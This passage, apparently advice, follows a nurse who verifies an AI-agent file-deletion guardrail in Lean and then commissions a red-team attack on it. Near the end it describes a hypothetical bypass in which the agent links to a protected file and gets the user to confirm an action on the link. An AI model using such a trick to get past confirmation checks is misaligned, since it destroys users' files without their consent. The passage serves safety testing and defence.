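She should replace it with one page that opens with a single theorem. Hers could be that the guardrail allows a deletion only if the user has confirmed that exact file, whatever sequence of requests the agent sends. Below it, she should name the system, the property, the environment and the assumptions, including that the agent can reach the files only through the guardrail. She should leave out her theory of why agents misbehave because, if it is any good, it will interest more people once they trust the theorem.

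The formal statement should be short enough to read in a few minutes. Hers is 25 lines of Lean and uses only standard definitions apart from "deletion", which she defines in full. She wrote it herself before asking a language model for the proof. Following a lesson from the P ≠ NP case, she also tries the same proof on a copy of the guardrail with the confirmation check removed, and Lean correctly rejects it.

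A reader should be able to run everything with one command that installs the right software versions, checks the proof and sends the guardrail 200 sample requests. The author tests this on a borrowed laptop first, because a specialist who gets an installation error may not try again.

She then writes that her claim would be false if anyone could make the agent destroy a file's contents, through the guardrail and without confirmation, in version 1.2 with default settings. Writing this down makes her notice that an agent could replace a file's contents with nothing, which her definition of "deletion" doesn't cover. She corrects the definition and proves the theorem again before a stranger spends any time on it.

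Finally, she asks a researcher who has published ways around similar tools to attack hers, since a general request for feedback is easy to ignore. In two sentences, she explains why her tool might resist those methods. She offers $1,000 for a day's work whatever the result, and another $1,000 for a successful attack. They agree beforehand on what counts as success and that the researcher may publish the outcome. If the researcher declines, she writes to another one individually instead of sending a mass message.

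Suppose the researcher gets past the guardrail after five hours by having the agent create a link to a protected file and then asking the user to confirm an action on the link. The nurse publishes the attack, adds it to her tests and changes the guardrail to follow links before asking for confirmation. In her next email, she can tell a second specialist exactly what the first one tried, how long it took and what she fixed.
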